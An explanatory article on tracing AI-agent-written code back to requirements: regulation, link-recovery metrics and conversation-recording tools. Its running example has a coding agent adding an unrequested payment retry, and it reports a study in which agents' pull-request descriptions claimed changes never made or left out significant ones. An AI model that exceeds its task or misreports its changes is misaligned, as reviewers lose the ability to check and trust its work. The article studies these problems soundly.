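# Tracing AI-generated code back to the requirements that justify it

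## What a trace link is and what it can claim

Requirements traceability is the practice of recording which parts of a software system exist because of which requirements. A requirement is a stated condition the software must meet, with an identifier such as R7. A trace link is a recorded association between a requirement and a piece of code, a test or a design document. All the links for one system make up its trace record. Engineers often keep the record as a table called a traceability matrix, with a row for each requirement, a column for each file and a mark wherever the two are linked.

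Makers of aircraft, cars and medical devices keep such records partly because their industries' rules require it. The practice is rare elsewhere. According to *Natural Language Processing for Requirements Traceability* (Guo, Steghöfer and colleagues, 2024), developers find links laborious to create and maintain, and avoid the work unless a regulation demands it. This gap matters more with coding agents, which are AI systems that plan, write, run and revise code with little human intervention. About 66% of developers used AI assistants or agents to implement software, according to a 2026 Stack Overflow survey cited in *Rethinking Requirement-to-Code Traceability Through Single-Agent and Multi-Agent Approaches* (Banerjee, Abualhaija and colleagues, 2026). The resulting code typically has no trace links, and *ReqToCode* (2026) adds that it stays that way unless a developer explicitly links it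 to a requirement.

### Following a requirement in both directions

The common definition of traceability comes from Orlena Gotel and Anthony Finkelstein's 1994 paper *An Analysis of the Requirements Traceability Problem*. It defines requirements traceability as "the ability to describe and follow the life of a requirement", forwards and backwards, from its origins through development to deployment and use, and through every revision on the way. The definition grew out of what *Grand Challenges of Traceability* (Antoniol, Cleland-Huang and colleagues, 2017) calls an extensive study with industrial practitioners. Pinheiro, in *Requirements Traceability*, draws attention to the verb "describe", since someone has to describe the life of a requirement before anyone can follow it.

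Forward tracing starts at a requirement and leads to the design, code and tests that came out of it. Engineers trace forward when a requirement changes and they need to know what else must change. Backward tracing starts at a piece of code or a failed test and leads to the requirement behind it. It can continue to the person, law or document that the requirement came from. Pinheiro treats this last step as a separate subject because it concerns events before the requirement entered any specification.

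The same marks in a matrix can be read forward along a row or backward down a column. An empty row suggests a requirement that nobody has implemented, while an empty column suggests orphan code, which is code that no requirement justifies. The ISO/IEC 15504-5 definition in ÉTS's glossary entry *traceability record* accordingly specifies a mapping in both directions.

### A payments system, and how fine a link should be

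Suppose a payments system has 50 requirements and 200 code files. There are 50 × 200 = 10,000 possible pairs of a requirement and a file, and suppose 300 of them, or 3%, are true links. These proportions are realistic. Dronology, a drone-control system that researchers use as a benchmark, has 57 requirements and 184 files, and Banerjee and colleagues count 393 true links among its 10,488 possible pairs, or 3.7%. True links can be even rarer. Guo and colleagues cite a NASA dataset with 235 high-level and 220 low-level requirements, where only 361 pairs, or 0.7% of those possible, are true links.

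Under requirement R7 of a payments system, a refund above 500 euros needs a second employee's approval. A developer asks a coding agent to implement R7. The agent opens the file that handles refunds and adds a function that checks for the second approval. It also adds an automatic retry that nobody requested, which sends the refund again if the payment provider does not answer. The tests pass and the developer accepts the change.

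Whether a trace record can reveal the retry depends first on its granularity, meaning the size of the piece of code each link points to. If the record links to whole files, as most benchmarks do, the link from R7 to the refunds file is correct but doesn't show the retry. If it links to methods (the named functions inside a file), the approval check has a link to R7 and the retry has none, so the gap becomes visible. *Tracybot* (Albu, Rosa and colleagues, 2026) traces single lines, but to the prompts a developer gave the agent rather than to requirements.

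Finer links take more work to create and maintain. If the 200 files hold ten methods each, the 10,000 possible pairs become 100,000, and somebody has to decide about them and keep the decisions current. One requirement can also still be spread over many places. In eTour, a tourism system used as another benchmark, the use case in which a tourist leaves feedback on a site has true links to six separate files. There is still a strong case for linking agent-written code by method rather than by file, because an agent can easily put requested and unrequested work into the same file in one go.

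### Links captured and links recovered

People make trace links either while the artifacts are being created or afterwards. *Empirical Studies on Software Traceability*, by Charalampidou, Ampatzoglou and colleagues, uses the standard terms "trace capture" for the first and "trace recovery" for the second. Trace recovery compares requirements with finished code and first produces a list of candidate links, which a tool has proposed and nobody has yet confirmed.

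Captured and recovered links look the same in the matrix but rest on different evidence. Someone who captures a link was present when the code was written, or used a tool that was running then, and so has some basis for saying that R7 was the reason for the code. The link can still be wrong from the start, for instance if a developer enters the number of whichever ticket happens to be open. A recovered link is inferred from resemblance. A tool that compares R7 with the refunds file will find refunds in both and may well propose a link from R7 to the retry for that reason, but the resemblance is not evidence of why the retry exists.

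One discussion group at the 2017 workshop that Antoniol and colleagues report on saw a practical advantage in recovery, because a project can take one or two people off other work to do the tracing afterwards and nobody else has to think about it. The same group listed the effort of finding and fixing missing links as a drawback. Guo and colleagues criticize the usual practice in regulated fields, where teams often assemble links late, as an afterthought for certification, and end up with links that are incomplete, incorrect, redundant or in conflict with each other. They also observe that most recovery methods do not distinguish between kinds of link. Someone who later relies on the record therefore needs to know how each link came about. A link can carry this information in the form of its author, its date and a comment on the reason for it.

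### What changes when an agent writes the code

Human programmers have long been criticised for not documenting their reasons. But a programmer who works out a design by hand leaves some of the reasoning in the names and structure of the code, and usually remembers some of the rest. When a developer works with an agent, much of the reasoning happens in conversation. In the usual course that Albu and colleagues describe, the developer states an aim, the agent proposes options, and the two settle on a plan over several messages. The final instruction may be no more than "go ahead". The developer then saves the code to the project's history as a commit, but the options, constraints and reasons remain in the developer's chat history, where colleagues cannot see them.

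Some decisions never appear in the conversation. An agent typically writes code, runs tests, fixes what fails and repeats, and *TraceCoder* (2026) points out that current systems discard this sequence once the final code exists. The agent may have added the retry in the payments system during such a loop, perhaps to get past a test failure when a simulated payment provider timed out. That would be an understandable reason, but a month later nobody could establish whether it was the real one.

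Asking the author isn't reliable either. A human author may have left the company or forgotten the reason, but she can say so. An agent's new session starts without the old conversation unless somebody saved it. If someone asks why the retry is there, the model will read the code and produce a sensible explanation for a retry, but that explanation isn't a memory of why it was added.

Even the explanation an agent gives at the time deserves some checking. In *Analyzing Message-Code Inconsistency in AI Coding Agent-Authored Pull Requests*, Gong, Pinna and colleagues (2026) examined 23,247 pull requests (proposed code changes, each with a description for reviewers) from five agents. In 406 of them, or 1.7%, the description clearly failed to match the code. The rate ranged from 0.4% to 8.7% across agents. The true figure may be higher, because the automatic measure caught only about 55% of the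 mismatches that human annotators had found in a validation sample. They also sorted 432 partly or wholly mismatched descriptions by type. In 45.4% of these, the agent claimed changes it had not made, and in 22.0% it left out significant changes it had made. A description that read "implements R7" without mentioning the retry would belong to the second group.

By contrast, *How AI Coding Agents Modify Code* (2026) found that agents' descriptions were generally consistent with their edits and, by its measures, slightly more similar to the code than human descriptions were. So a reviewer can usually trust an agent's account of what changed. But similarity to the code is not evidence of why it changed, and neither study tested that.

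Storey (2026), in *From Technical Debt to Cognitive and Intent Debt*, calls this loss intent debt. A project accumulates it when nobody writes down what the system is for, what limits it must respect and why it was designed as it was, or when the written account goes out of date. Storey distinguishes it from technical debt, which lies in poor code, and cognitive debt, which lies in a team's fading understanding of its own system. A project can have high intent debt and little cognitive debt, as in the small projects Storey has described where everybody understands the goals but nothing is documented. Problems start when a new colleague or an agent needs the reasons and has nowhere to look them up.

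Storey argues that a team can clean up bad code later but should capture intent when it makes a decision, because recovering intent afterwards is difficult and sometimes impossible. The essay offers no measurements and relies on experience, chiefly that of a student team whose progress had stalled by week eight because no member could explain the earlier design decisions. Storey also reports that some practitioners disagree and think people can reconstruct whatever they need to know later. For trace links, both sides are partly right. An engineer can often work out which requirement a function concerns by comparing the two texts, but she cannot work out from the code who approved the retry, because that information was never there.

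### Five claims that a record may make

Someone who presents a trace record to show that code is "traced" may be making any of five claims, and each needs its own evidence.

| Claim | Question | Evidence that would support it |
|---|---|---|
| Origin | What produced this code? | A log or label made when the agent or person wrote it |
| Relevance | Which requirement does it concern? | A comparison of the code with the requirement's text |
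| Authorisation | Who approved that purpose? | A dated decision by a named person entitled to make it |
| Satisfaction | Does the code meet the requirement? | Tests or a review against the requirement's text |
| Coverage | Is any link missing? | A search of the code outside the existing links |

None of the five implies the next, as the R7 change shows.

Knowing where code came from does not establish which requirement, if any, it concerns. Suppose the company's complete logs prove that one agent session produced both the approval check and the retry in the payments system. The two functions have the same origin, but only one of them does what R7 requires. Origin labels still have some value. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) describes a laboratory study by Tang and colleagues in which 28 developers were poor at recognising machine-generated code unaided. Those who knew that the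 code was generated searched and verified more, and repaired it better, but they still had to do the verification themselves.

The approval check is clearly relevant to R7, but the relevance of the retry is arguable. An engineer might link the retry to R7 because it sends the refunds that R7 restricts, so anyone who changes R7 should look at the retry too. That link is defensible as a claim about relevance, but it does not show that anyone approved the retry. Suppose the head of finance approved R7, which contains nothing about sending refunds twice. The developer accepted the code that included the retry, but she may not have noticed it, and accepting the code does not mean she decided that the system should have a retry.

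The requirement itself may also lack approval. In spec-driven development, where a written specification comes first and a coding agent implements it, the agent may have drafted the specification as well. Each function can then link to a relevant requirement that no person decided on. An auditor has to trace the requirement back to its source to find this out.

Code can be linked to a requirement without satisfying it. The head of finance approved R7 and the approval check exists because of R7, but the check may still be wrong. If it counts two approvals without testing whether they come from different employees, one employee can click twice and release 5,000 euros. A linked test might not catch this. Pinheiro distinguishes the tests someone has assigned to a requirement from the tests that really test it. The links alone are enough to identify the first group, but identifying the second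 normally requires reading the test and the requirement together.

Suppose a customer is due a refund of 300 euros. The provider pays it but its reply gets lost, so the code retries and sends the refund again, and 600 euros leave the company without a second approval. Each payment is under the limit, so every test that checks R7 one payment at a time will pass. Whether the code has violated R7 depends on whether "a refund" means a single payment or the total the customer gets back, and the requirement's author probably never considered the question.

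Even if the company repairs all this and the code linked to R7 meets it, the links may not cover all the code that R7 applies to. For example, staff may also be able to issue refunds from an administration page whose code is in a separate file, with no approval check and no link to R7. A reviewer who follows the links from R7 will find only code that meets it and will miss that file. Lost origin data has a similar effect. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* warns that labels which disappear when developers merge code leave "a confident but incomplete history".

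Simple counts are a poor guide to coverage. Guo and colleagues describe one proposed measure of completeness, the percentage of artifacts with at least one link, which a tool can compute automatically. In the payments system, 50 links could cover every requirement and score 100% on the requirements side, with 250 of the 300 true links missing. Coverage also determines how far anyone can trust a finding of orphan code. The retry's empty column shows that no requirement justifies it only if the record is complete at the level of methods. Otherwise, somebody may just have forgotten a link.

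### Precision, recall and F2

Researchers score a link recovery tool by comparing its proposals with a ground truth, the set of links that people have agreed to treat as correct. Write TP (true positives) for the proposed links that are in the ground truth, FP (false positives) for the proposed links that are not, and FN (false negatives) for the correct links that the tool failed to propose. Then:

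Precision = TP / (TP + FP)

Recall = TP / (TP + FN)

Precision is the share of proposed links that are correct. Recall is the share of correct links that the tool proposed. The percentage of right answers would be useless here, because a tool that proposed no links for the payments system would still classify 9,700 of the 10,000 pairs correctly.

Suppose instead that a tool proposes 400 links and 240 of them are correct. Its precision is 240/400 = 0.60 and its recall is 240/300 = 0.80. (The precision is generous; tools measured on real benchmarks mostly do worse.) To rank tools by one number, researchers combine the two in an F-score, and in traceability they often choose F2, which gives recall more weight:

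F2 = 5 × precision × recall / (4 × precision + recall)

This tool has precision 0.60 and recall 0.80, so F2 = 5 × 0.60 × 0.80 / (2.40 + 0.80) = 0.75. Another tool with those values reversed would get only 0.63, although the two would tie on a score that weighted precision and recall equally.

F2 favors recall because of the work left to the analyst after the tool runs. Banerjee and colleagues argue that she can reject a wrong proposal by looking at it, but to find a missing link she may have to search everything the tool did not propose. In the example, she has 400 proposals to check and 9,600 remaining pairs with 60 true links somewhere among them. She still has to check the proposals, and two tools with the same F2 can leave her with very different amounts of checking.

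When the ground truth consists of judgements about which code concerns which requirement, these scores measure relevance, and recall also partly measures coverage. They do not measure origin, authorisation or satisfaction. Calculating recall requires the full list of 300 true links, and a company that had this list would not need the tool. In practice the company can only estimate recall, by having someone search a sample of the code by hand and count the links that the tool missed there.

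## What regulators and auditors ask of trace links

Regulators and assessors in the aircraft, car and medical-device industries ask for trace links for two reasons. Links let them check that a manufacturer identified a particular hazard, built something to control it and tested the result. Links are also indirect evidence of good practice, since a team that can trace its code has probably planned it too. Coding agents weaken the second reason because they can fill in a whole traceability matrix in minutes. A full matrix no longer shows that anyone worked carefully, so what each link has to prove matters more.

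According to *ReqToCode*, the rules of all three industries demand that every requirement be traceable to its implementation and its verification. This is about right for critical aircraft software. Elsewhere, the links can end well before they reach the code, and some rules cover only safety-related requirements.

### Aircraft software

The main standard for aircraft software is DO-178C, which the US standards body RTCA published in 2011. It is not a law. Under a 2017 circular from the US Federal Aviation Administration, *Airborne Software Development Assurance Using EUROCAE ED-12( ) and RTCA DO-178( )*, manufacturers may show in other ways that their software is airworthy, but one that chooses DO-178C must satisfy every objective for its software's level. The level depends on the worst effect that a software fault could have on the aircraft, and ranges from Level A, where the effect could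 be catastrophic, down to Level E, which has no objectives. The European counterpart, EASA's *AMC 20-115D Airborne Software Development Assurance Using EUROCAE ED-12 and RTCA DO-178*, matches the American circular as far as practicable.

DO-178C distinguishes high-level requirements, which state what the software must do, from low-level requirements, which are detailed enough for a programmer to write the code directly. *Explicate ’78* (Holloway and Graydon, 2018), a NASA study for the FAA, sets out the standard's objectives level by level. At Level D, the developer has to show that the finished program complies with the high-level requirements and trace those requirements to the requirements of the larger system. Objectives for low-level requirements and source code begin at Level C. From Level C up, the developer must trace in both directions between high-level and low-level requirements,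 and between low-level requirements and source code.

This extra layer makes the links much more informative. In the payments system, R7 would be a high-level requirement, and one low-level requirement under it might be that the program rejects a second approval from the employee who gave the first. That requirement must link to code that compares the two employees. In the faulty version, where one employee can give both approvals by clicking twice, a reviewer would find no such code, whereas a link from R7 to the refunds file would not have revealed the fault.

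DO-178C also has a procedure for code like the automatic retry. A developer who wants to keep the retry must write a low-level requirement for it. Nothing in R7 calls for a retry, so the new requirement has no parent and is known as a derived requirement. Developers must pass derived requirements to the people who assess the safety of the whole system, so someone outside the programming team learns about the retry and can object to it.

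NASA's similar rule for its own projects, *SWE-052*, requires managers of software in the three most critical classes to link design components to code in both directions. When they find an orphan element, the project team discusses it with assurance staff, and they add the missing requirement if they decide the element is necessary. The discussion matters because an agent could otherwise close the gap in the record by writing the requirement itself.

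DO-178C also uses test coverage to find code that the requirements do not explain. Developers must derive their tests from the requirements and then measure which parts of the code the tests never ran. *Object code verification*, a page by the testing-tool maker LDRA, quotes the standard's reason that tests based on requirements may not exercise all of the code. If no test of R7 simulates a payment provider that fails to answer, the retry code never runs and the measurement reveals it. At Level A, developers must also verify any machine instructions the compiler generates that do not trace directly to source statements.

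For satisfaction, the developer must show from Level C upwards that the source code complies with the low-level requirements. Level B adds independence, meaning that someone other than the author checks the code. DO-178C allows a tool to do the equivalent of a person's check, but its drafters, writing in 2011, did not consider one agent reviewing another's work. A manufacturer who wanted to count such a review as independent would have to persuade the certification authority.

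Holloway and Graydon also looked for the reasoning behind the objectives and mostly did not find it. Neither DO-178C nor its supporting documents explain, for instance, why compliance, accuracy, consistency and traceability together are enough for high-level requirements at Level D. They also point out that DO-178C can treat correct software as safe only because a separate process is supposed to make the system's requirements adequate for safety. Trace links can show that the code follows from those requirements, but every link would still be right if R7 had set the limit at 50,000 euros by mistake.

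### Cars and medical devices

ISO 26262, the functional safety standard for road vehicles, requires links from each safety requirement to its source at the level above, to the requirements derived from it or its realisation in the design, and to the specification for verifying it. This general rule does not specify how detailed links into the source code must be. A manufacturer can satisfy it with links that end at a design element, although the standard separately requires the code to follow the design.

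The medical software standard IEC 62304 requires the developer to plan for traceability between system requirements, software requirements, software system tests and the measures that control risks. For software that could contribute to an injury, it also calls for a chain of links from a hazardous situation to the software item involved, the specific cause in that item, the measure against it and the check that the measure works. A software item can be any identifiable part of a program, large or small. Another clause requires an audit trail from each change to the request for it and the approval of that request. Few other clauses in these rules require a link to support authorisation.

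Manufacturers who seek US approval for a medical device also follow the Food and Drug Administration's guidance *Content of Premarket Submissions for Device Software Functions* (2023). The guidance is not binding, but it describes what reviewers generally expect. The manufacturer gives every hazard an identifier and traces it through a software requirement and a design specification to unit, integration and system tests, but the chain does not include source code. For an infusion pump, the hazard might be that the pump repeats a dose after losing a connection. A reviewer could follow that hazard to the requirement that prevents the second dose, the design that implements the requirement and the test results that show it works.

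How much the manufacturer submits to FDA depends on how much harm a fault could cause. If a fault could present a probable risk of death or serious injury before any safeguards, FDA recommends Enhanced documentation, which includes a design specification showing how the design implements all the requirements. At the Basic level, the manufacturer keeps the design specification on file, and FDA may ask for it.

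The guidance also recommends that designers write the specification before the code, as "a prospective activity rather than documented retrospectively", and leave programmers few decisions to improvise. Spec-driven development fits this recommendation, but an agent that writes the code first and a matching specification afterwards goes against it, even though the documents might look identical.

When FDA issued the guidance, the US quality regulation required a designated individual to review and approve the design requirements, and the manufacturer to record the date and signature. The revised regulation, in effect since 2 February 2026, incorporates the international standard ISO 13485, which also requires approval of the design inputs and a method for tracing design outputs back to them. Such an approval would cover R7 but not the retry.

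None of these rules requires a link from a function to the person or program that wrote it, so none covers origin. The rules compare as follows on the other four claims.

| Rule | How far down the links must go | Claims they support |
|---|---|---|
| DO-178C, Levels A to C | Source code, through low-level requirements | Relevance, satisfaction, coverage |
| DO-178C, Level D | High-level requirements and their tests | Relevance, satisfaction |
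| ISO 26262 | Design and verification, for safety requirements | Relevance, satisfaction, coverage of the safety requirements |
| IEC 62304 | Tests, and software items where there is a hazard | Relevance, satisfaction, authorisation of changes |
| FDA guidance | Design specification and tests | Relevance, satisfaction, with separate approval of requirements |

### The EU's AI Act and Cyber Resilience Act

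Neither of the EU's two recent laws on digital products requires companies to link each piece of code to a requirement. The AI Act regulates AI systems, not ordinary software that an AI wrote. Its main documentation duties apply to providers of high-risk systems, such as software that assesses people's creditworthiness. The payments system is not one of these, even if an agent wrote every line of it.

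Under the EU AI Act, a provider of a high-risk system has to document the main design choices and the reasons for them, which is close to the information lost when an agent's conversation disappears. The documentation must also cover any pre-trained systems or third-party tools used in development. That could include a coding agent, although the wording more naturally refers to components. The Act also requires high-risk systems to log events automatically, but those logs record what the system does in operation, not how it was written. The Act as adopted in 2024 applied most of these duties from 2 August 2026. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing them to no later than December 2027 for uses such as credit scoring and August 2028 for AI inside regulated products. The amended text sets the date that applies to each provider.

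The text of the AI Act gives little support to the claim, made by some writers on AI-assisted programming, that the Act pushes companies to credit AI for the code it writes. Article 50 requires providers of systems that generate synthetic audio, images, video or text to mark the output as artificial in a machine-readable form, and does not mention source code. Even if code counts as text, the duty falls on the company that supplies the coding agent, not the company that uses the code. Users of AI must disclose generated text only when they publish it to inform the public on matters of public interest. A company may still have good reasons outside the Act to label agent-written code.

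The Cyber Resilience Act reaches many more companies, because it covers most hardware and software products sold in the EU that have a data connection. Medical devices, certified aviation products and most road vehicles are exempt because they have their own rules. Since 11 September 2026, manufacturers have had to report actively exploited vulnerabilities and severe security incidents. Most other duties apply from 11 December 2027, when manufacturers will need a cybersecurity risk assessment, a description of the product's design and development, test reports and a list of its software components. The risk assessment must show how the product implements the Act's security requirements, so it amounts to a coarse trace from requirement to product. The component list would include a library that an agent had added to the refunds code, but not its purpose.

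### Rules for code that an agent wrote

Recent documents from regulators and standards bodies in these industries mostly concern AI inside the product. The FDA's draft guidance of January 2025 covers medical devices with AI functions, the European aviation agency's November 2025 proposal on trustworthy AI covers AI in aviation systems, and ISO/PAS 8800, a 2024 specification for road vehicles, covers AI in the vehicle. When an agent writes conventional code, the older rules apply in much the same way as when a person writes it.

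In aviation, a coding agent is a development tool. If a tool replaces or reduces a required activity and nobody verifies its output in the usual way, DO-178C requires the manufacturer to qualify it by producing formal evidence that it can be relied on. Qualifying a large language model would be difficult because the same instruction can produce different code on different days. The practical alternative is to leave the agent unqualified and review and test its code exactly as if a person had written it. This saves less than it first appears to, because someone still needs low-level requirements to compare the code with, and at Level B and above the reviewer must not be the code's author.

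### How well manufacturers complied before agents

Manufacturers had trouble with these rules long before agents arrived. In *Strategic Traceability for Safety-Critical Projects*, Mäder, Jones and colleagues (2013) examined the traceability information in ten submissions prepared for the FDA by manufacturers and found nine widespread problems, which made it harder for the regulator to evaluate product safety promptly. They judged that such information is often so weak that it casts doubt on the product.

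In a 2014 study, Rempel, Mäder and colleagues checked projects' trace links against guidelines more systematically. They turned each guideline into a model of which kinds of document should link to which, then compared a project's actual links with the model to find missing paths, redundant links and inconsistencies. They applied the method to seven safety-critical systems from several industries. All the projects had made some attempt to follow their guidelines, but none fully conformed.

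Both samples are small, and full conformity is a demanding standard, so these results do not show that most links in such records are wrong. But the companies were in regulated industries, knew that outsiders would inspect their work, and had human authors to ask. A company that now submits a trace record for agent-written code has fewer of these advantages. Agents might make the clerical work easier, since a program can quickly detect that a kind of link is missing. Links that are present but wrong are a harder problem, and comparing a project with a model of its guideline does not detect them.

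### Whether trace links help the people who use them

*ReqToCode* cites a survey by Ruiz and colleagues in which 80% of 55 practitioners named cost as the main barrier to traceability. For companies outside regulated industries, the expense makes sense only if the links help someone do their work.

The best evidence that trace links help developers maintain software comes from a controlled experiment by Patrick Mäder and Alexander Egyed, who gave 71 participants real maintenance tasks from two existing software projects. The participants did half of the tasks with trace links from requirements to code and half without. They sketched their solutions on paper instead of programming them, so that the results would depend on their understanding of what to change and not on their coding skill. With links, they worked 24% faster on average and produced 50% more correct solutions.

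These are large effects, and the comparison supports a causal conclusion because the experimenters decided who had links for which task. But the participants received their links ready-made, so the result does not account for the effort of creating them or keeping them correct. *ReqToCode* cites the experiment and adds that stale links are actively harmful because they mislead developers. This is plausible, but the experiment did not test stale links; it only compared having links with having none. All the participants were also people. An agent can search a whole codebase in seconds, so it may gain less from links that show where to look, or it may gain more from links that show why the code is there.

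Rempel and Mäder studied how the completeness of trace links relates to defects in 24 medium-sized and large open-source projects. They identified four development activities that depend on trace links and measured how completely each project's links supported each activity. Using a regression model for counts, they found that more complete links went with a lower defect rate for three of the four activities.

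They concluded that more complete traceability reduces defects, but their data are observational and can't establish that. A careful team is likely to both record its links and test its code well, and the testing might explain the lower defect rate. The study does make it harder to dismiss trace links as paperwork that matters only to certifiers, since most of these projects didn't need certification. But it gives no reason to expect that a company could lower its defect rate by having an agent generate missing links afterwards, because the care behind the original links may be what prevented the defects.

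There is even less evidence from companies. Tian, Wang and colleagues (2021) reviewed 63 studies from 2000 to 2020 in *The Impact of Traceability on Software Maintenance and Evolution*. The most common benefit was that changes were easier to handle, and the main cost was establishing and maintaining the links. They concluded that the field still needed strong evidence from industry, and observed that most software organisations hesitate to adopt traceability because they cannot tell whether it would pay for itself.

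## Recording the conversation that produced the code

Trace links take a lot of work to create. When a coding agent writes the code, software can do part of that work, because the agent is itself a program whose activity can be recorded. Several tools now save a developer's conversation with the agent in the background and link each line of code to the messages that led to it. Most of these tools rely on Git, which most developers use to keep the history of their code as a series of commits.

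### How Tracybot ties a line to a prompt

Albu and colleagues built Tracybot, a free add-on for the code editor VS Code. It works with the agents Claude Code, Codex and OpenCode. Suppose the developer of the payments system uses Tracybot while implementing R7. She asks the agent how to add a second approval, and it proposes two designs. She picks one and adds that the second approver must be a different employee. The agent revises its plan, and she types "go ahead".

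Tracybot saves a snapshot of the project just before the agent edits the refunds file and another just after. The difference between the two contains only the agent's changes, so the developer's own earlier edits aren't counted as the agent's work. In OpenCode, the add-on can read the session directly. With Claude Code and Codex, Tracybot uses hooks, which are short commands that run automatically at fixed events, such as the end of a file edit. The snapshots are Git commits, but Tracybot keeps them separate from the project's ordinary history.

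Tracybot then has to decide which messages belong to the change, because "go ahead" alone would mean nothing to a later reader. It groups the message that triggered the edits, called the build prompt, with the earlier messages that planned the change without touching any code, the agent's replies, and the edits themselves. This group is called a Tasklet. The grouping is easy in OpenCode because the developer switches between a planning mode and a building mode. For Claude Code and Codex, Tracybot takes up to five earlier messages from the same session that changed no files. The limit of five is a guess about how people work. If the developer mentioned the different-employee condition in the first of seven planning messages, the Tasklet will omit it. It will also include any unrelated question she asked just before "go ahead", such as one about currencies.

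When she commits the code, a hook adds a Git note containing the identifier of the chain of snapshots. Git stores this short text alongside the commit without altering the commit itself. Before anything leaves her computer, Tracybot drops the snapshots of files that are not in the commit, so her abandoned experiments stay private. Colleagues who download the project also receive the note and the remaining snapshots. Other hooks reattach the notes when a developer rewrites the Git history, though attribution can still get lost over time.

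A colleague who later opens the refunds file can switch to a view that highlights the agent's lines. Tracybot produces this view by following each line through the commits and snapshots and filtering out what the developer wrote. If the colleague clicks the line that compares the two employees, he sees the full Tasklet, including the design the developer rejected, and can open any earlier Tasklets that changed the same line.

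### When a person edits the agent's code

Developers often reformat or rename things in code that an agent wrote, and they should not get credit for the whole function when they do. Tracybot therefore compares the old and new versions of each changed block using BLEU, a machine translation metric that measures, on a scale from 0 to 1, how many short runs of words two texts share. If the score is above 0.75, a threshold that users can adjust, the agent keeps the credit.

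The score measures how much of the text changed, regardless of what the change means. Suppose a developer raises R7's limit in the code from 500 to 50,000 euros. The standard BLEU formula counts matching runs of one to four words or symbols. If the limit is in the middle of a line of fifteen words and symbols, the old and new lines score about 0.80 and the agent keeps the credit. In the middle of a line of ten, the same edit scores about 0.66 and the developer gets the credit. A human decision that removes most of R7's protection can therefore stay credited to the agent and linked to a conversation in which nobody discussed it.

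Tracybot's makers drew two different conclusions about its similarity threshold of 0.75. They showed 24 people screenshots of five cases, and in four of them more than 83% agreed with the tool's attribution. In the November 2026 paper, they took this as support for the threshold. In the June 2026 thesis behind the paper, Albu and colleagues gave more weight to the fifth case and concluded that an arbitrary similarity threshold is unreliable. The thesis's interpretation is better, because agreement on a few chosen examples cannot establish that a threshold works on ordinary edits.

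The rest of the evaluation is just as preliminary. Five practitioners and two students watched a demonstration and discussed it in a focus group. They liked that using Tracybot would require no extra work. The 24 survey participants were mostly students, and two of them had also been in the focus group. On a six-point scale, 17 rated the interface 4 or higher for intuitiveness, and 21 rated the Tasklet 4 or higher for how clearly it represents the developer's intent. Nobody in either group used the tool, so the results indicate that people find the idea appealing, but not whether Tracybot helps reviewers understand a change better.

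### Sessions, prompts and planned tasks

Other tools link code to larger or smaller pieces of conversation. Readers have to search through a piece that is too long to find the reason for the code, while one that is too short may leave the reason out.

Cursor, which makes a code editor with a built-in agent, links each line of code to an agent session. A session lasts from when the developer starts the agent until they close it, so one session might cover R7, a currency bug and an update to three libraries. The Cursor Blame feature shows a brief summary instead of the full conversation, but the summary will usually omit the options that the developer considered and rejected. The feature is available only on Cursor's Enterprise plan, and a team administrator has to enable it. It may not always work as intended. In a thread on Cursor's forum, *Cursor 2.4*, a user reported that the conversation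 summary was empty and that the tool had credited him with 30% of a change the agent had written entirely.

Git AI, an open-source extension whose makers are now part of OpenAI, also uses hooks and Git notes. Its note lists the lines written in each session, the agent and model, the person involved and a link to the full session. Albu and colleagues class it with the tools that link to whole sessions, but its makers now describe a finer link, to the single tool call (one action by the agent, such as a file edit) that produced the line. The reader can then see when in the session the agent wrote the approval check, but she would still have to scroll up to find the messages where it was planned.

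PromptTrace goes to the other extreme. According to Albu and colleagues, it links each line to the one prompt that introduced it and shows the changes that prompt produced. This works well when a developer puts the whole request into one message, but if the developer plans first, the link may lead only to a message that says "go ahead".

GitHub, the largest code-hosting site, records sessions of its own agent, Copilot. Since March 2026, every commit by the version of Copilot that runs on GitHub's servers has included a permanent link to the full session log, according to GitHub's *Trace any Copilot coding agent commit to its session logs* (2026). The commit lists Copilot as the author and the person who gave it the task as co-author. The link applies to the whole commit, so a reader who wants to know about the retry has to find the relevant part of the log.

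Each company keeps its own format, so a team that uses several agents ends up with incompatible records. Cursor's *Agent Trace* (2026) proposes a common format. Each record lists ranges of lines in each file, groups them by the conversation that produced them, and labels each contributor as human, AI, mixed or unknown. Supporters include Cognition, Google's Jules team and the makers of Git AI. The consultancy Thoughtworks, in its own *Agent Trace* (2026), rated the format "Assess" after seeing early interest from teams.

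Agent Trace makes a link to the conversation optional. The specification's example of a minimal valid record shows only that an AI wrote lines 1 to 50 of a file. A company could therefore have valid records for all its AI-generated code without recording the reasons for any of it. The format has no dedicated field for a requirement, although a list of related resources could include a link to R7. It is still at version 0.1.0, and tool makers must decide where to store the records and what to do when a developer rewrites the Git history.

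All these tools start from what a person typed, but *TraceCoder*, an experimental system, starts from the tests that an agent's code failed. Whenever a test fails and the agent repairs the program, TraceCoder saves the failure message with every snippet of code that changed. In 30 small programming tasks, about three in ten snippets had at least one such record. For the retry, the record could preserve the simulated payment provider's timeout, which is missing from the conversation. But TraceCoder attaches the same failure message to everything the agent changed in that round of repairs. If the agent had added the retry while fixing a rounding error, TraceCoder would record the rounding error as the reason for the retry.

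| Tool | What it links the code to | What a reader can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Cursor Blame | A session, in summary | Rejected options and the reasons for the choice |
| Git AI | A tool call within a session | Which earlier messages planned the edit |
| GitHub's Copilot logs | A session, from each commit | Which part of the log concerns which line |
| PromptTrace | A single prompt | The plan, if the prompt is only "go ahead" |
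| Tracybot | A planned task | Early planning, with Claude Code and Codex |
| Agent Trace | A conversation | The conversation itself, if the record has no link |
| TraceCoder | A failed test | Reasons for code that never failed a test |

Grouping the conversation by planned task makes the most sense for recovering reasons, because it matches how developers decide on a change. Linking to the whole session is safer where that grouping might fail, because a reader can work through extra conversation but can't recover messages the tool left out. This holds only if the full text is available, not just a summary.

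### What the recorded text is worth

A saved conversation contains both the person's requests and the agent's descriptions of its own work, and the two are not equally trustworthy.

The person's messages are the more valuable part of the conversation. Git AI gives an example in which an engineer wants to know why some code avoids a ready-made library for sending usage data. The saved session shows that a colleague had told the agent that the program must not wait for the data to be sent before closing, so the two of them designed a way to send it in the background. The example comes from a company promoting its product, but it illustrates well a constraint that a reader could only guess at from the code. Albu and colleagues also cite an eye-tracking study by Khojah and colleagues in which some practitioners used the prompt to guide their review of AI-written code.

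The agent's account of its work needs checking against the code. Gong and colleagues found 406 clearly mismatched pull-request descriptions, but their detector catches only fairly crude faults. It compares the length of the description with the size of the change, looks for the kinds of files the description mentions, and checks that the wording suits the type of task. A description that mentioned new tests when no test file had changed would score lower. One that mentioned the approval check but omitted the retry would probably pass, because both functions are in the same file.

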